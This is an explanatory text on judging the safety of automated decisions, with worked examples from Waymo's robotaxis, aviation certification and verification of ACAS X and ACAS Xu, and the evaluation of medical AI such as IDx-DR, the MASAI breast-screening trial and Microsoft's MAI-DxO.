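The fleet has a positive risk balance, since 35 fewer people die each year. But someone who only walks now faces more danger, and the people in the cars get all the benefit. This could happen without anyone intending it, for example if the cars rarely hit each other but drive too fast past places where people step into the road.

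The case for this fleet is hard to dismiss, because 35 more people would die each year without it. But the choice is rarely between this exact fleet and no fleet. If the company slowed its cars near pedestrians and cut those deaths from 50 to 35, both groups would be safer than before. The separate figures for each group are useful mainly because, unlike the total, they show that the company has something to fix.

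A European Commission report in 2020 recommended that no category of road user should face more harm. Under Britain's weaker draft safety principles, makers need only avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. A strict ban on any increase would be hard to enforce from crash counts. If a regulator checked 20 groups whose risks had not changed, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would look significantly worse by luck.

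Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are down by more than 80% for each group, so there is no sign that it has moved risk onto them. But those categories don't separate children from adults, and therefore can't show whether the cars are equally safe around schools.

### Why Britain refused to set a number

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act already builds in a positive risk balance, because its aim is safer roads overall. Some people wanted the government to set a numerical standard as well, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance matching the safest drivers. The Department for Transport decided against this in its June 2026 draft, for three main reasons.

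Small fleets can't supply enough data to establish a low death rate. Koopman and Widen cite a British rate of about one death per 192 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 576 million miles without a death, more than twice Waymo's total, to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher.

The department also found it hard to choose a fair benchmark. Safety varies between types of road, local data are sparse, and official statistics may not include every collision. Some police forces have had problems collecting data, which makes local comparisons less reliable.

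The last reason is that ministers have to decide whether to approve a car before it has carried the public in large numbers, and collision figures arrive afterwards. In the meantime, ministers can use simulations, track tests and small trials.

The objections about data and timing are convincing reasons not to make a crash rate a condition of approval, but weaker reasons to have no numerical target at all. The Act also requires ministers to assess the cars' performance every year once they are in use, and by then collision data will exist. Injury rates could become informative after a few million miles. The government could set a target for that stage without delaying approval, although it would still need a sound benchmark.

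### A good record and a bad decision

Waymo's record with pedestrians doesn't show that 17 mph was a careful speed for the taxi on 24th Street. The Santa Monica crash is presumably one of the seven in the table, and average drivers would have had 93, but Waymo avoided those other crashes elsewhere. A fleet could have an excellent accident rate because it brakes quickly at junctions, even if it passes every school queue too fast. Suppose it passed such queues 100,000 times a year, and the extra speed added a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a child each time. On average, it would hit one more child a year, and its overall injury rate would hardly change.

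The crash also doesn't prove that the good record is false, because a policy much safer than the average driver will still make some bad decisions. Even if the taxi was clearly going too fast, the table would still show seven injury crashes with pedestrians where average drivers would have had 93.

A bad decision may still reveal a fault that the overall accident rate does not show. If Waymo's engineers found that the software did not account for queues outside schools, they would need to correct it in every car. The company's safety record would be a good reason to keep the fleet running in the meantime, perhaps away from schools at drop-off time.

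## How aviation checks decisions against written requirements

Aircraft makers must convince the authorities that a system is safe before it carries passengers, so they can't first build up an accident record in service, as Waymo did. They also can't afford enough test flights to show that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. Instead, they write down what each system must do and collect evidence that it does exactly that. Under this approach, a decision is correct if it conforms to the requirement.

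### From a hazard to a line of code

Three industry documents describe most of the process: ARP4761A for safety assessment, ARP4754B for developing the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C for software. An airliner's *ground spoilers*, for example, are wing panels that rise after touchdown to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. If they all rose in flight, the aircraft could crash.

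1. Engineers assess the hazards. They list the ways a function could fail and rate the worst effect of each, here "catastrophic".
2. The rating sets a failure target for the function.
3. It also sets a *design assurance level* from A to E, which determines how much checking the software needs.
4. Engineers write requirements, from "raise the spoilers only on the ground" down to individual sensor readings, and trace every piece of code back to one of them.
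5. They test the software against the requirements and measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that the tests have exercised. Code that no test reaches may do something nobody asked for.

| Worst effect | Target per flight hour | Level | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | The separate effect of every condition |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | Every branch |
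| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every line |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | No coverage rule |
| None | None | E | No coverage rule |

The targets apply to whole functions, including hardware that wears out at rates engineers can measure. Software doesn't wear out, so its level reflects how carefully it was developed rather than a measured failure rate. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D.

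The coverage rule for level A is easiest to see in an example. A simplified version of the spoiler logic on the Airbus A320 is

raise the spoilers if (left wheels loaded AND right wheels loaded) OR wheels spinning fast.

Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to show that each condition can change the result by itself:

| Left loaded | Right loaded | Spinning fast | Spoilers |
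|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Rise |
| No | Yes | No | Stay down |
| Yes | No | No | Stay down |
| Yes | No | Yes | Rise |

In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed in Warsaw on a very wet runway. It touched down fast on its right wheels, and the left wheels followed about nine seconds later. Until then the tyres were slipping on the water without spinning up, so the aircraft was in the state shown in the table's second row. The spoilers stayed down, as the requirement specified. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

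Testing against that requirement could not have exposed the problem, because the requirement itself called for the spoilers to stay down. Under ARP4754B, engineers are also supposed to check that the requirements are right, but to catch this problem, someone has to think of an aircraft landing on one set of wheels on a flooded runway.

### Training breaks the chain

Suppose a company wants a camera system that finds the runway in haze. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) names perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering can't readily solve. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make a runway, so engineers train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers, or *weights*, until its answers match the labels.

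The pictures are now part of the requirement. If none shows a snow-covered runway, the effect is the same as a missing requirement, but reviewers can't find the gap by reading a document.

Engineers also can't trace the detailed design that training produces, such as a weight of 0.37 in the fourth layer, directly to what the function needs. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the two standards bodies' joint committee, identifies this as the main gap. The committee has been working on the problem since 2019.

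Code coverage fails most completely for neural networks. A simple network's code repeats the same few operations, which are multiplying, adding and replacing negative numbers with zero, so a single picture can run every line. An engineer could replace all the weights with random numbers and still report 100% coverage, even though the network could no longer find a runway.

### ACAS X and the price of an alert

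For ACAS X, a family of systems for avoiding mid-air collisions, engineers wrote a model and a computer worked out the individual decisions from it. The engineers therefore determined those decisions only indirectly.

The older system on airliners, TCAS, uses hand-written rules. When two aircraft come too close, it gives the pilots an *advisory*, such as an instruction to climb. In 2002, TCAS advised a Russian airliner over Überlingen, Germany, to climb and a cargo jet to descend, while an air traffic controller ordered the Russian crew to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. TCAS never reversed its advisories, and engineers later improved its rules for reversing them.

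Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe the newer method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They treat an encounter between two aircraft as a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of repeated choices under uncertainty. It has four parts:

- states, such as the two aircraft's relative height, their climb rates, the time until they pass and the last advisory;
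- actions, such as "climb", "descend" or no advisory;
- the probability that each action leads from one state to another in the next second;
- a cost for each bad event or unwanted action.

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action chosen, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters. A computer then finds the cheapest action in every state by solving

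J(s) = minimum over a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)].

J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′. The computer starts from the moment the aircraft pass and works backwards, one second at a time. It stores the results in a large table, where the system on the aircraft looks them up. Because the sensors are imprecise, the system averages over the states the aircraft might be in.

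This is the expected-utility method from Jackson's drug case, with costs in place of utilities and many choices in a row. Suppose a near-collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 10. In some state, the risk of a near-collision is 0.5% without an alert and 0.1% with one. The expected costs are

no alert: 0.005 × 10,000 = 50

alert: 10 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 20,

so the system should alert. If the designers raise the cost of an alert to 50, alerting costs 60 and silence becomes the correct choice. Nothing about the two aircraft has changed.

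The penalty for a reversal works similarly. If it is too low, the system will reverse its advice whenever the other aircraft moves slightly, even though pilots who have just begun to climb need time to change direction. If it is too high, the system will stick with bad advice.

Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed the logic with funding from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance*, describe how they repeatedly changed the costs, recomputed the table and ran simulations until the system was safe enough without disrupting traffic or irritating pilots. The costs are therefore settings that produce acceptable behaviour, not figures derived from the value of a life.

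Standards committees published the finished tables in the 2018 standard for the airliner version. Equipment makers have to reproduce the tables' answers, and DO-178C still works for that. Evidence on whether those answers are good comes separately, from simulation.

### Millions of encounters and one ratio

Researchers built statistical models of how aircraft meet from radar recordings of real traffic, and used them to generate millions of simulated encounters. They count a *near mid-air collision* whenever two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The main score is

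risk ratio = near-collisions with the system ÷ near-collisions without it.

Suppose a million encounters produce 2,000 near-collisions without the system. With the system, 150 of those still happen, and its advice causes 30 more in encounters that would otherwise have been safe. The risk ratio is 180 ÷ 2,000 = 0.09, so the system reduces the risk by 91%. Analysts report the 30 separately because steering aircraft into danger is a different fault from acting too late.

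A designer could lower the ratio further by making the system alert at the slightest risk, but pilots who receive many needless advisories may stop following them. Suppose system A has a ratio of 0.05 when pilots obey, but alerts so often that they ignore 10% of its advisories. If an ignored advisory leaves the original risk in place, the real ratio is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145.

System B has a ratio of 0.08 when pilots obey, but it alerts rarely and they ignore only 2%:

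0.98 × 0.08 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.098.

The system that looks less safe on paper leaves about a third less risk in practice. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that ACAS X had both a lower collision risk and fewer alerts than TCAS in their simulations, so it did not require this trade-off.

The risk ratio is reliable only if the simulated encounters resemble real ones, which becomes less certain as drones and air taxis change the traffic. It is also an average, so, like a fleet's accident rate, it can be excellent even when the table contains bad entries for rare situations. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories in the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin and colleagues worked out mathematically which advisories would keep two aircraft apart under stated assumptions. They found cases where the version of ACAS X they examined gave advice that conflicted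 with their result.

### What Reluplex proved

ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, can also advise turns. An early prototype needed more than 2 gigabytes of tables, a lot for certified aircraft electronics. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the tables. This cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000 and hardly changed the drone's behaviour in simulation.

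But simulation can't try every combination of distance, angle and speed, and a network might do something strange between two tested points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that can prove statements about every input in a range.

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" examines 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to a loss of vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five options (no advisory, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the option with the lowest score is chosen. Each network has 300 units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, so each unit is either on or off. Once you fix which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations that a standard method can solve. However, there are 2³⁰⁰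 on-off patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex therefore starts with most units undecided and splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only when it has to. Unless time runs out, the search ends with either a proof of the statement being checked or an input that makes it false.

In one check, Reluplex proved that the networks never rate "no advisory" as the best option when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft moving fast. Another check failed. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", a network should only repeat that advice or drop it, but Reluplex found an input that produced something else. Ordinary testing could easily have missed that input.

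Some of these checks took hours in 2017. The ACAS Xu networks have since become a standard test for programs that do such checks, and the best programs now complete most of the original ones in seconds. Researchers have also proved limited properties of far larger image-recognition networks, usually that a small change to a picture can't change the network's answer.

Proving that a network satisfies a property is still much weaker than proving that it makes good decisions. The property about the intruder ahead rules out "no advisory", but a network that always turned the drone towards the intruder would satisfy it. The property also covers only one instant, whereas avoiding a collision takes a series of advisories.

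Bak and Tran (2022) tested the whole series in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that followed each advisory instantly, and an intruder that only flew straight, all of which favoured the system. They still found starting positions from which the networks led the drone into a collision. The earlier proofs were valid but had not ruled this out. The result applies to the prototype networks, whereas the published ACAS Xu standard uses tables.

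Researchers could add "the aircraft never collide" to the list of statements to prove, but before adding "the system never alerts needlessly" they would have to decide how much risk justifies an alert. That would mean considering the costs again.

### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decided that if requirements and code aren't enough to justify a learned component, part of the justification must come from its data and training. EASA calls this approach *learning assurance*. Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA as saying that the main difficulty is guaranteeing that training on samples "can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data".

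For the runway finder, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers define the operational design domain, such as the airports, weather, light and approach angles, and set requirements. One might be that the system misses no more than 1 runway in 1,000.
2. They collect and label pictures that cover the whole domain, and keep some aside for the final test.
3. They choose a type of network and a training method, record their reasons, and train it.
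4. Testers who did not train the network try it on the reserved pictures. They also check that small changes, such as a smear on the lens, don't upset it.
5. Engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, often by rounding its weights.
6. They test it again on that hardware, because rounding can change its answers.
7. After approval, the operator watches for signs that performance is getting worse or that conditions have moved away from the training data.

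Engineers draw the usual development process as a V, with design running down the left side and testing up the right. *Learning assurance* needs two Vs, one for the trained network and one for the version that runs on the aircraft, so the diagram looks like a W.

Step 2 is probably the hardest. By the rule of three, 3,000 test pictures without a miss would support the claimed miss rate of 1 in 1,000. But if only 1% of them show snow, there are just 30 pictures of snowy runways, which can only support a miss rate below about 1 in 10 for those conditions. The pictures also have to be independent, and 3,000 frames from three landings are closer to three independent trials than to 3,000.

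*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses road signs to distinguish three kinds of gap. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may hardly appear in the training images. A network may also fail to learn a sign that is in the images because of how the engineers set up the training. More data would help with the rare sign, but not necessarily with the one the network failed to learn.

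Regulators also need accepted methods for measuring all this. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for such methods in a two-year research project managed by EASA. The project covered generalisation, the completeness of data, and robustness (EASA, 2026).

Learning assurance changes what "correct" means. The SAE and EUROCAE slides classify a finished model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds. A runway finder that misses 1 runway in 2,000 is therefore correct if the agreed threshold allows that rate, even though each miss is a wrong answer. Under DO-178C, a wrong answer from ordinary code would be a fault to trace and explain.

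### Which learned systems the rules would allow

By December 2026, European and American regulators had published a good deal of guidance on learned components, but the main rules and standards were still drafts.

| Document | Status | Learning it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026; replies pending in September | Supervised and unsupervised |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
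| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Supervised, with training finished before use, up to level C |
| FAA roadmap | Released in August 2024, not a regulation | Treats fixed systems separately from ones that keep learning |

*Supervised learning* uses examples labeled with the right answers, like the runway pictures. *Unsupervised learning* looks for patterns in data without such answers. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and learns from rewards, which is a natural way to train a policy. *Symbolic AI* works with explicit rules and facts.

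EASA's NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them under human oversight. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. In September the agency still described that as a future step, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

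The concept paper goes further but is less binding, because it is guidance for future rules. The last full version, from March 2024, covered assistance and human-machine teams. The draft that EASA (2026) released in June also explores "advanced automation", including operations where the human is remote or absent.

ED-324/ARP6983 is the joint committee's standard. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on aircraft computing hardware, predicts that EASA will recognise it as a way to comply with the coming rules. In August 2025, the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the end of December as the target, followed by a study of reinforcement learning in mid-2027.

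The draft excludes any component that must be developed to level A or B, and any that keeps learning in flight. Makers develop the collision-avoidance logic in TCAS to level B, so the draft would probably exclude a network doing the same job. It would also exclude a driving policy like the taxi's if aviation's categories applied to cars, because a failure that could kill even one pedestrian would count as at least hazardous.

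In the United States, the FAA's main document is a plan, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It presents systems that learn their abilities as a new challenge for safety work, and distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed in use, from *learning* AI, which keeps adapting. It warns that adapting systems may get worse, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The FAA holds the designer, "not the AI itself", responsible for meeting requirements. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, still recommends developing AI-specific standards and certification processes.

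This caution excludes some systems that might save lives, such as a learned collision-avoidance system that works better than the current tables. But the caution is reasonable for a first standard, because the methods for checking generalisation are new and a fault in widely used equipment could affect thousands of aircraft.

### A simple monitor with a safe fallback

A learned component might still do part of a more critical job if something simpler can overrule it. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, describes this arrangement, called *runtime assurance*. The complex function, which may be a neural network, flies the aircraft in normal conditions. A simple monitor checks for danger, and a switch hands control to a simple fallback if the monitor detects any. Engineers can check the monitor, switch and fallback in the traditional way, so they don't have to prove that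 the network is always right.

Suppose a network flies a delivery drone that must never cross a boundary. The drone is doing 20 m/s, the monitor and switch take half a second to act, and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The drone needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

to stop, so the monitor must take over at least 50 m from the boundary. The drone then stays inside whatever the network does, provided that the position sensor, brakes and monitor work. The price is that the network can't use the last 50 m at that speed, even on occasions when it would have turned back in time.

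The US Air Force has used a similar idea in its F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot in place of the complex function. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot has blacked out, an automatic system rolls it upright and pulls up. The system has saved more than ten pilots. Its designers ranked avoiding the ground third, after doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interfering.

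In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to ACAS Xu by combining neural networks with a safety net. The safety net contains a small part of the original table, for situations where they could not guarantee the networks' answers. This saves memory, but it can't make the drone's decisions any better than the table's because it doesn't correct bad entries.

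The monitor also needs trustworthy information. A monitor that checks position can use a simple sensor, but one that has to recognise a child needs its own learned component. Engineers can add software that detects unfamiliar inputs, but Hodge and colleagues warn that in complex surroundings it is hard to tell when a system has left its domain. The fallback must also be safe. A drone may be able to hover, but an airliner can't stop in mid-air, and a taxi that stops abruptly in traffic may cause a crash.

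Even with perfect sensors and a safe fallback, a monitor needs a definition of "unsafe". The F-16's designers could define it as hitting the ground, and the drone's designers could define it as crossing a line on a map. A monitor on the Santa Monica taxi could easily have enforced the 25-mph limit, but the taxi was traveling at 17 mph, so the monitor would not have intervened. Slowing the taxi before the child appeared would have required a lower limit for passing school queues, and nobody has agreed on one.

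## How medicine tests decisions against diagnoses and patient outcomes

A diagnosis is easier to score than a driving decision, such as how fast to pass a school queue, because a patient either has a disease or doesn't. Researchers can compare each of a diagnostic system's answers with a *reference standard*, the best available method of establishing the true answer, such as a biopsy or a panel of specialists. A choice of treatment is much harder to score, because nobody can see how the same patient would have done on a different treatment.

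### Sensitivity, specificity and the graders' own mistakes

A diagnostic test can miss people who have a disease or give a positive result for people who don't. Its *sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its *specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative.

IDx-DR is a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) compared its answers with those of expert graders for 819 people, counting anything worse than mild damage as disease.

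| | Graders found disease | Graders found none |
|---|---|---|
| **IDx-DR detected disease** | 173 | 65 |
| **IDx-DR did not** | 25 | 556 |

sensitivity = 173 ÷ (173 + 25) ≈ 87.4%

specificity = 556 ÷ (556 + 65) ≈ 89.5%

A patient who gets a positive result wants to know how likely she is to have the disease. In this trial, 173 of the 238 participants who tested positive had it, or about 73%. That percentage depends on how common the disease is, and about a quarter of the participants had it. If only 5% had it, the same system would detect about 44 of the 50 sick people in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 100 healthy people, so fewer than a third of its positive results would be correct.

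These formulas treat the graders as infallible. Suppose that 200 people in 1,000 really have the disease, and that the graders find 180 of them but also wrongly mark 40 healthy people as sick. Now give the same people to a perfect system. The graders have marked 220 people as sick, and the system agrees about only 180 of them, so its measured sensitivity is

180 ÷ 220 ≈ 82%.

A system that never makes a mistake would have a measured specificity of 760 ÷ 780, or about 97%, and would appear to miss nearly a fifth of cases. A system that copied every mistake the graders made would score 100% on both sensitivity and specificity. An imperfect reference standard therefore understates a good system's accuracy if their mistakes are unrelated, and overstates a system's accuracy if it shares the reference's mistakes.

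An almost identical version of IDx-DR had achieved 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study where the graders used the same pictures as the software. In the trial, the graders had three-dimensional pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina, so they could find disease that didn't show in the software's pictures. This probably explains part of the drop to 87%. Abràmoff and colleagues also point to less skilled photographers and a less selected group of patients.

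A different kind of scan found swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, but graders had identified only 6 of them, even with the better photographs. IDx-DR gave 16 of the 19 a positive result, although other damage to the eye may have triggered some of those results.

### A pass mark fixed before the trial

Abràmoff and colleagues ran the trial in the first seven months of 2017 at ten ordinary primary care practices, with 900 people who had diabetes and no known eye damage. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took better pictures, and three expert readers graded those by majority vote without seeing the system's answers. The system's maker, IDx, paid for the trial, so an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept IDx away from it until the end.

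The team had set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity in advance, with advice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). After a planned statistical adjustment, the system scored 87.2% and 90.7%. But to pass the formal test, the data only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. The 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial is convincing evidence that the true sensitivity is above 75%, but not that it is above 85%.

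The system gave no answer for 33 people because their pictures were too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. Another 40 lacked a complete expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if all 40 gradings had gone against the system, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which still passes the formal test.

In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. "Autonomous" meant that no doctor had to check the pictures or the result. IDx-DR decided only whether a practice should refer adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of eye damage to an eye doctor, who would examine those referred and choose any treatment. It didn't replace a full eye examination. In the trial, it gave a negative result to 6 of 11 people with a possible sign of glaucoma, a disease it was not designed to find. *Artificial intelligence in retinal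 care* adds that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which is unusual.

How much disease a practice finds depends on how many patients take the test as well as on its accuracy. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. If 100 people have eye disease, a perfect examination that half of them attend will find 50 cases, while a test with 87% sensitivity that all of them take on the spot will find 87. A later randomised trial, ACCESS, supports this reasoning. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, autonomous screening raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%.

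### Waiting two years for the right answer

In breast screening, part of the reference standard arrives late. Doctors can't biopsy every woman with a clear scan, so they learn about many missed cancers only when symptoms appear. Cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next appointment are called *interval cancers*.

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and it also helped them read the scans, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than standard screening and reduced radiologists'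 reading work by 44%, with no significant rise in false alarms.

The final results, released in January 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a 12% reduction. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial's main purpose was to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, and it did. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI.

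The sensitivity figures need some care. Researchers calculate them by dividing the cancers found at screening by those plus the interval cancers:

with AI: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

without AI: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74.0%.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Some may be dangerous cancers found a round early, which is the purpose of screening. Others might never have harmed anyone, but finding them raises measured sensitivity just as much. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but later screening rounds will provide better evidence, since women in the AI group should then have fewer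 cancers left to find.

An interval cancer also doesn't prove that the radiologist made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with such cancers. They found visible signs in 37 and none in the other 82. A radiologist who cleared one of those 82 scans turned out to be wrong, but the decision was probably right given what the scan showed. Hindsight may also have inflated the count of 37.

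### Microsoft's simulated patients

The systems described so far each answer one question about one kind of image. A doctor with a new patient also has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in Science of MAI-DxO, an AI system that makes this series of decisions.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study. They turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulations. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the doctor or AI asks for it. Another language model, the judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts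 as correct, because the patient's care would be largely the same as under the published diagnosis. When physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the judge's pass-or-fail verdict on only five.

MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). General physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

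A strict judge or a few bad cases can't explain gaps this large. Their relevance to medical care is less clear, partly because Microsoft compared its system with generalists working alone, while a hospital would send many of the journal's patients to a team of specialists. The journal also selects cases for their interesting answers, so the 83% is weak evidence of how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold.

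The simulation is another limit. If a doctor orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper generates a realistic result. Because the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, these made-up results could contain hints. Nori and colleagues had physicians check 508 of its responses for such hints, and the physicians found eight possible problems but no leaked diagnosis. A simulated patient also can't forget a symptom, refuse a scan or get worse while waiting for one.

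The emergency cases come from hospital records, and the "right" answer is presumably what the hospital's doctors concluded. A system that noticed something they had missed would then be marked down. The same weakness applied to the eye graders, and it probably matters more here than for the journal's cases, which experts have studied at length.

HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that current language models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the alternatives a doctor should consider. A wrong list can lead to harmful tests even if the final diagnosis is right.

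Another study in Science, described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), tested an OpenAI model on the records of real patients whom a Boston emergency department had already treated. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at several points between arrival and admission. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same hospital, where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently.

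### Reweighting the patients that doctors treated

A doctor's diagnosis doesn't change which disease the patient has, but the choice of treatment determines which outcome we can observe. If a patient dies after receiving a drug, we can't tell from the records whether he would have lived without it.

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of decisions made by someone else, here the doctors, to estimate how a new policy would have performed. Hospitals want such estimates because, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) notes, they usually can't run an untested policy on patients to see what happens.

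The most common method is *importance weighting*. Analysts keep the patients for whom the doctor happened to do what the new policy would have done. They then give more weight to those whose treatment was unusual, since each of them has to stand in for many similar patients whom the doctors treated differently. If the new policy always makes a definite choice, the weight is 1 divided by how often doctors make that choice for such patients. Here are four invented patients:

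| Patient | Doctor's choice | How often doctors choose this for such patients | New policy agrees? | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Drug | 80% | Yes | 1.25 | Survived |
| Ben | Drug | 50% | Yes | 2 | Died |
| Carla | No drug | 10% | Yes | 10 | Survived |
| Dev | Drug | 90% | No | 0 | Died |

Two of the four survived, so the doctors' survival rate is 50%. The estimate for the new policy is the survivors' weight divided by the total weight:

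(1.25 + 10) ÷ (1.25 + 2 + 10 + 0) ≈ 85%.

The new policy looks far better than the doctors, but nearly all of the improvement comes from Carla. If she had died, the estimate would be 1.25 ÷ 13.25, or about 9%. Statisticians measure this fragility with the *effective sample size*, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

13.25² ÷ (1.25² + 2² + 10²) ≈ 1.7.

The estimate is about as reliable as one based on 1.7 patients.

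Long treatments make this much worse, because the weights multiply at each decision and a single disagreement reduces a patient's weight to zero. Suppose doctors make 18 decisions about each patient and agree with the new policy 70% of the time, independently at each step. The share of patients who match it throughout is

0.7¹⁸ ≈ 0.16%,

so a database of 10,000 patients supplies about 16 usable ones.

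Waymo would have a similar problem if it tried to estimate from its recordings how safe it would be to pass school queues at 12 mph. If its cars never pass them that slowly, weighting the recordings won't make an estimate possible.

### When the doctors knew something the records don't

Importance weighting also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Suppose 200 patients look identical in a database, but half are frail, which a doctor can see at the bedside. A drug raises every patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and doctors give it mostly to the frail patients.

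| | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust patients | 18 of 20 survive | 64 of 80 survive |
| Frail patients | 40 of 80 survive | 8 of 20 survive |
| Everyone | 58% | 72% |

An analyst who can't see frailty will estimate that 72% of patients would survive if none were given the drug, compared with 65% under the doctors' decisions. In fact, only 60% would survive. The harmful policy looks better because the doctors gave the drug to the patients most likely to die. This is *hidden confounding*, a more general form of the problem with the pneumonia patients who had asthma. More records would make the analyst more confident in the wrong estimate without correcting it.

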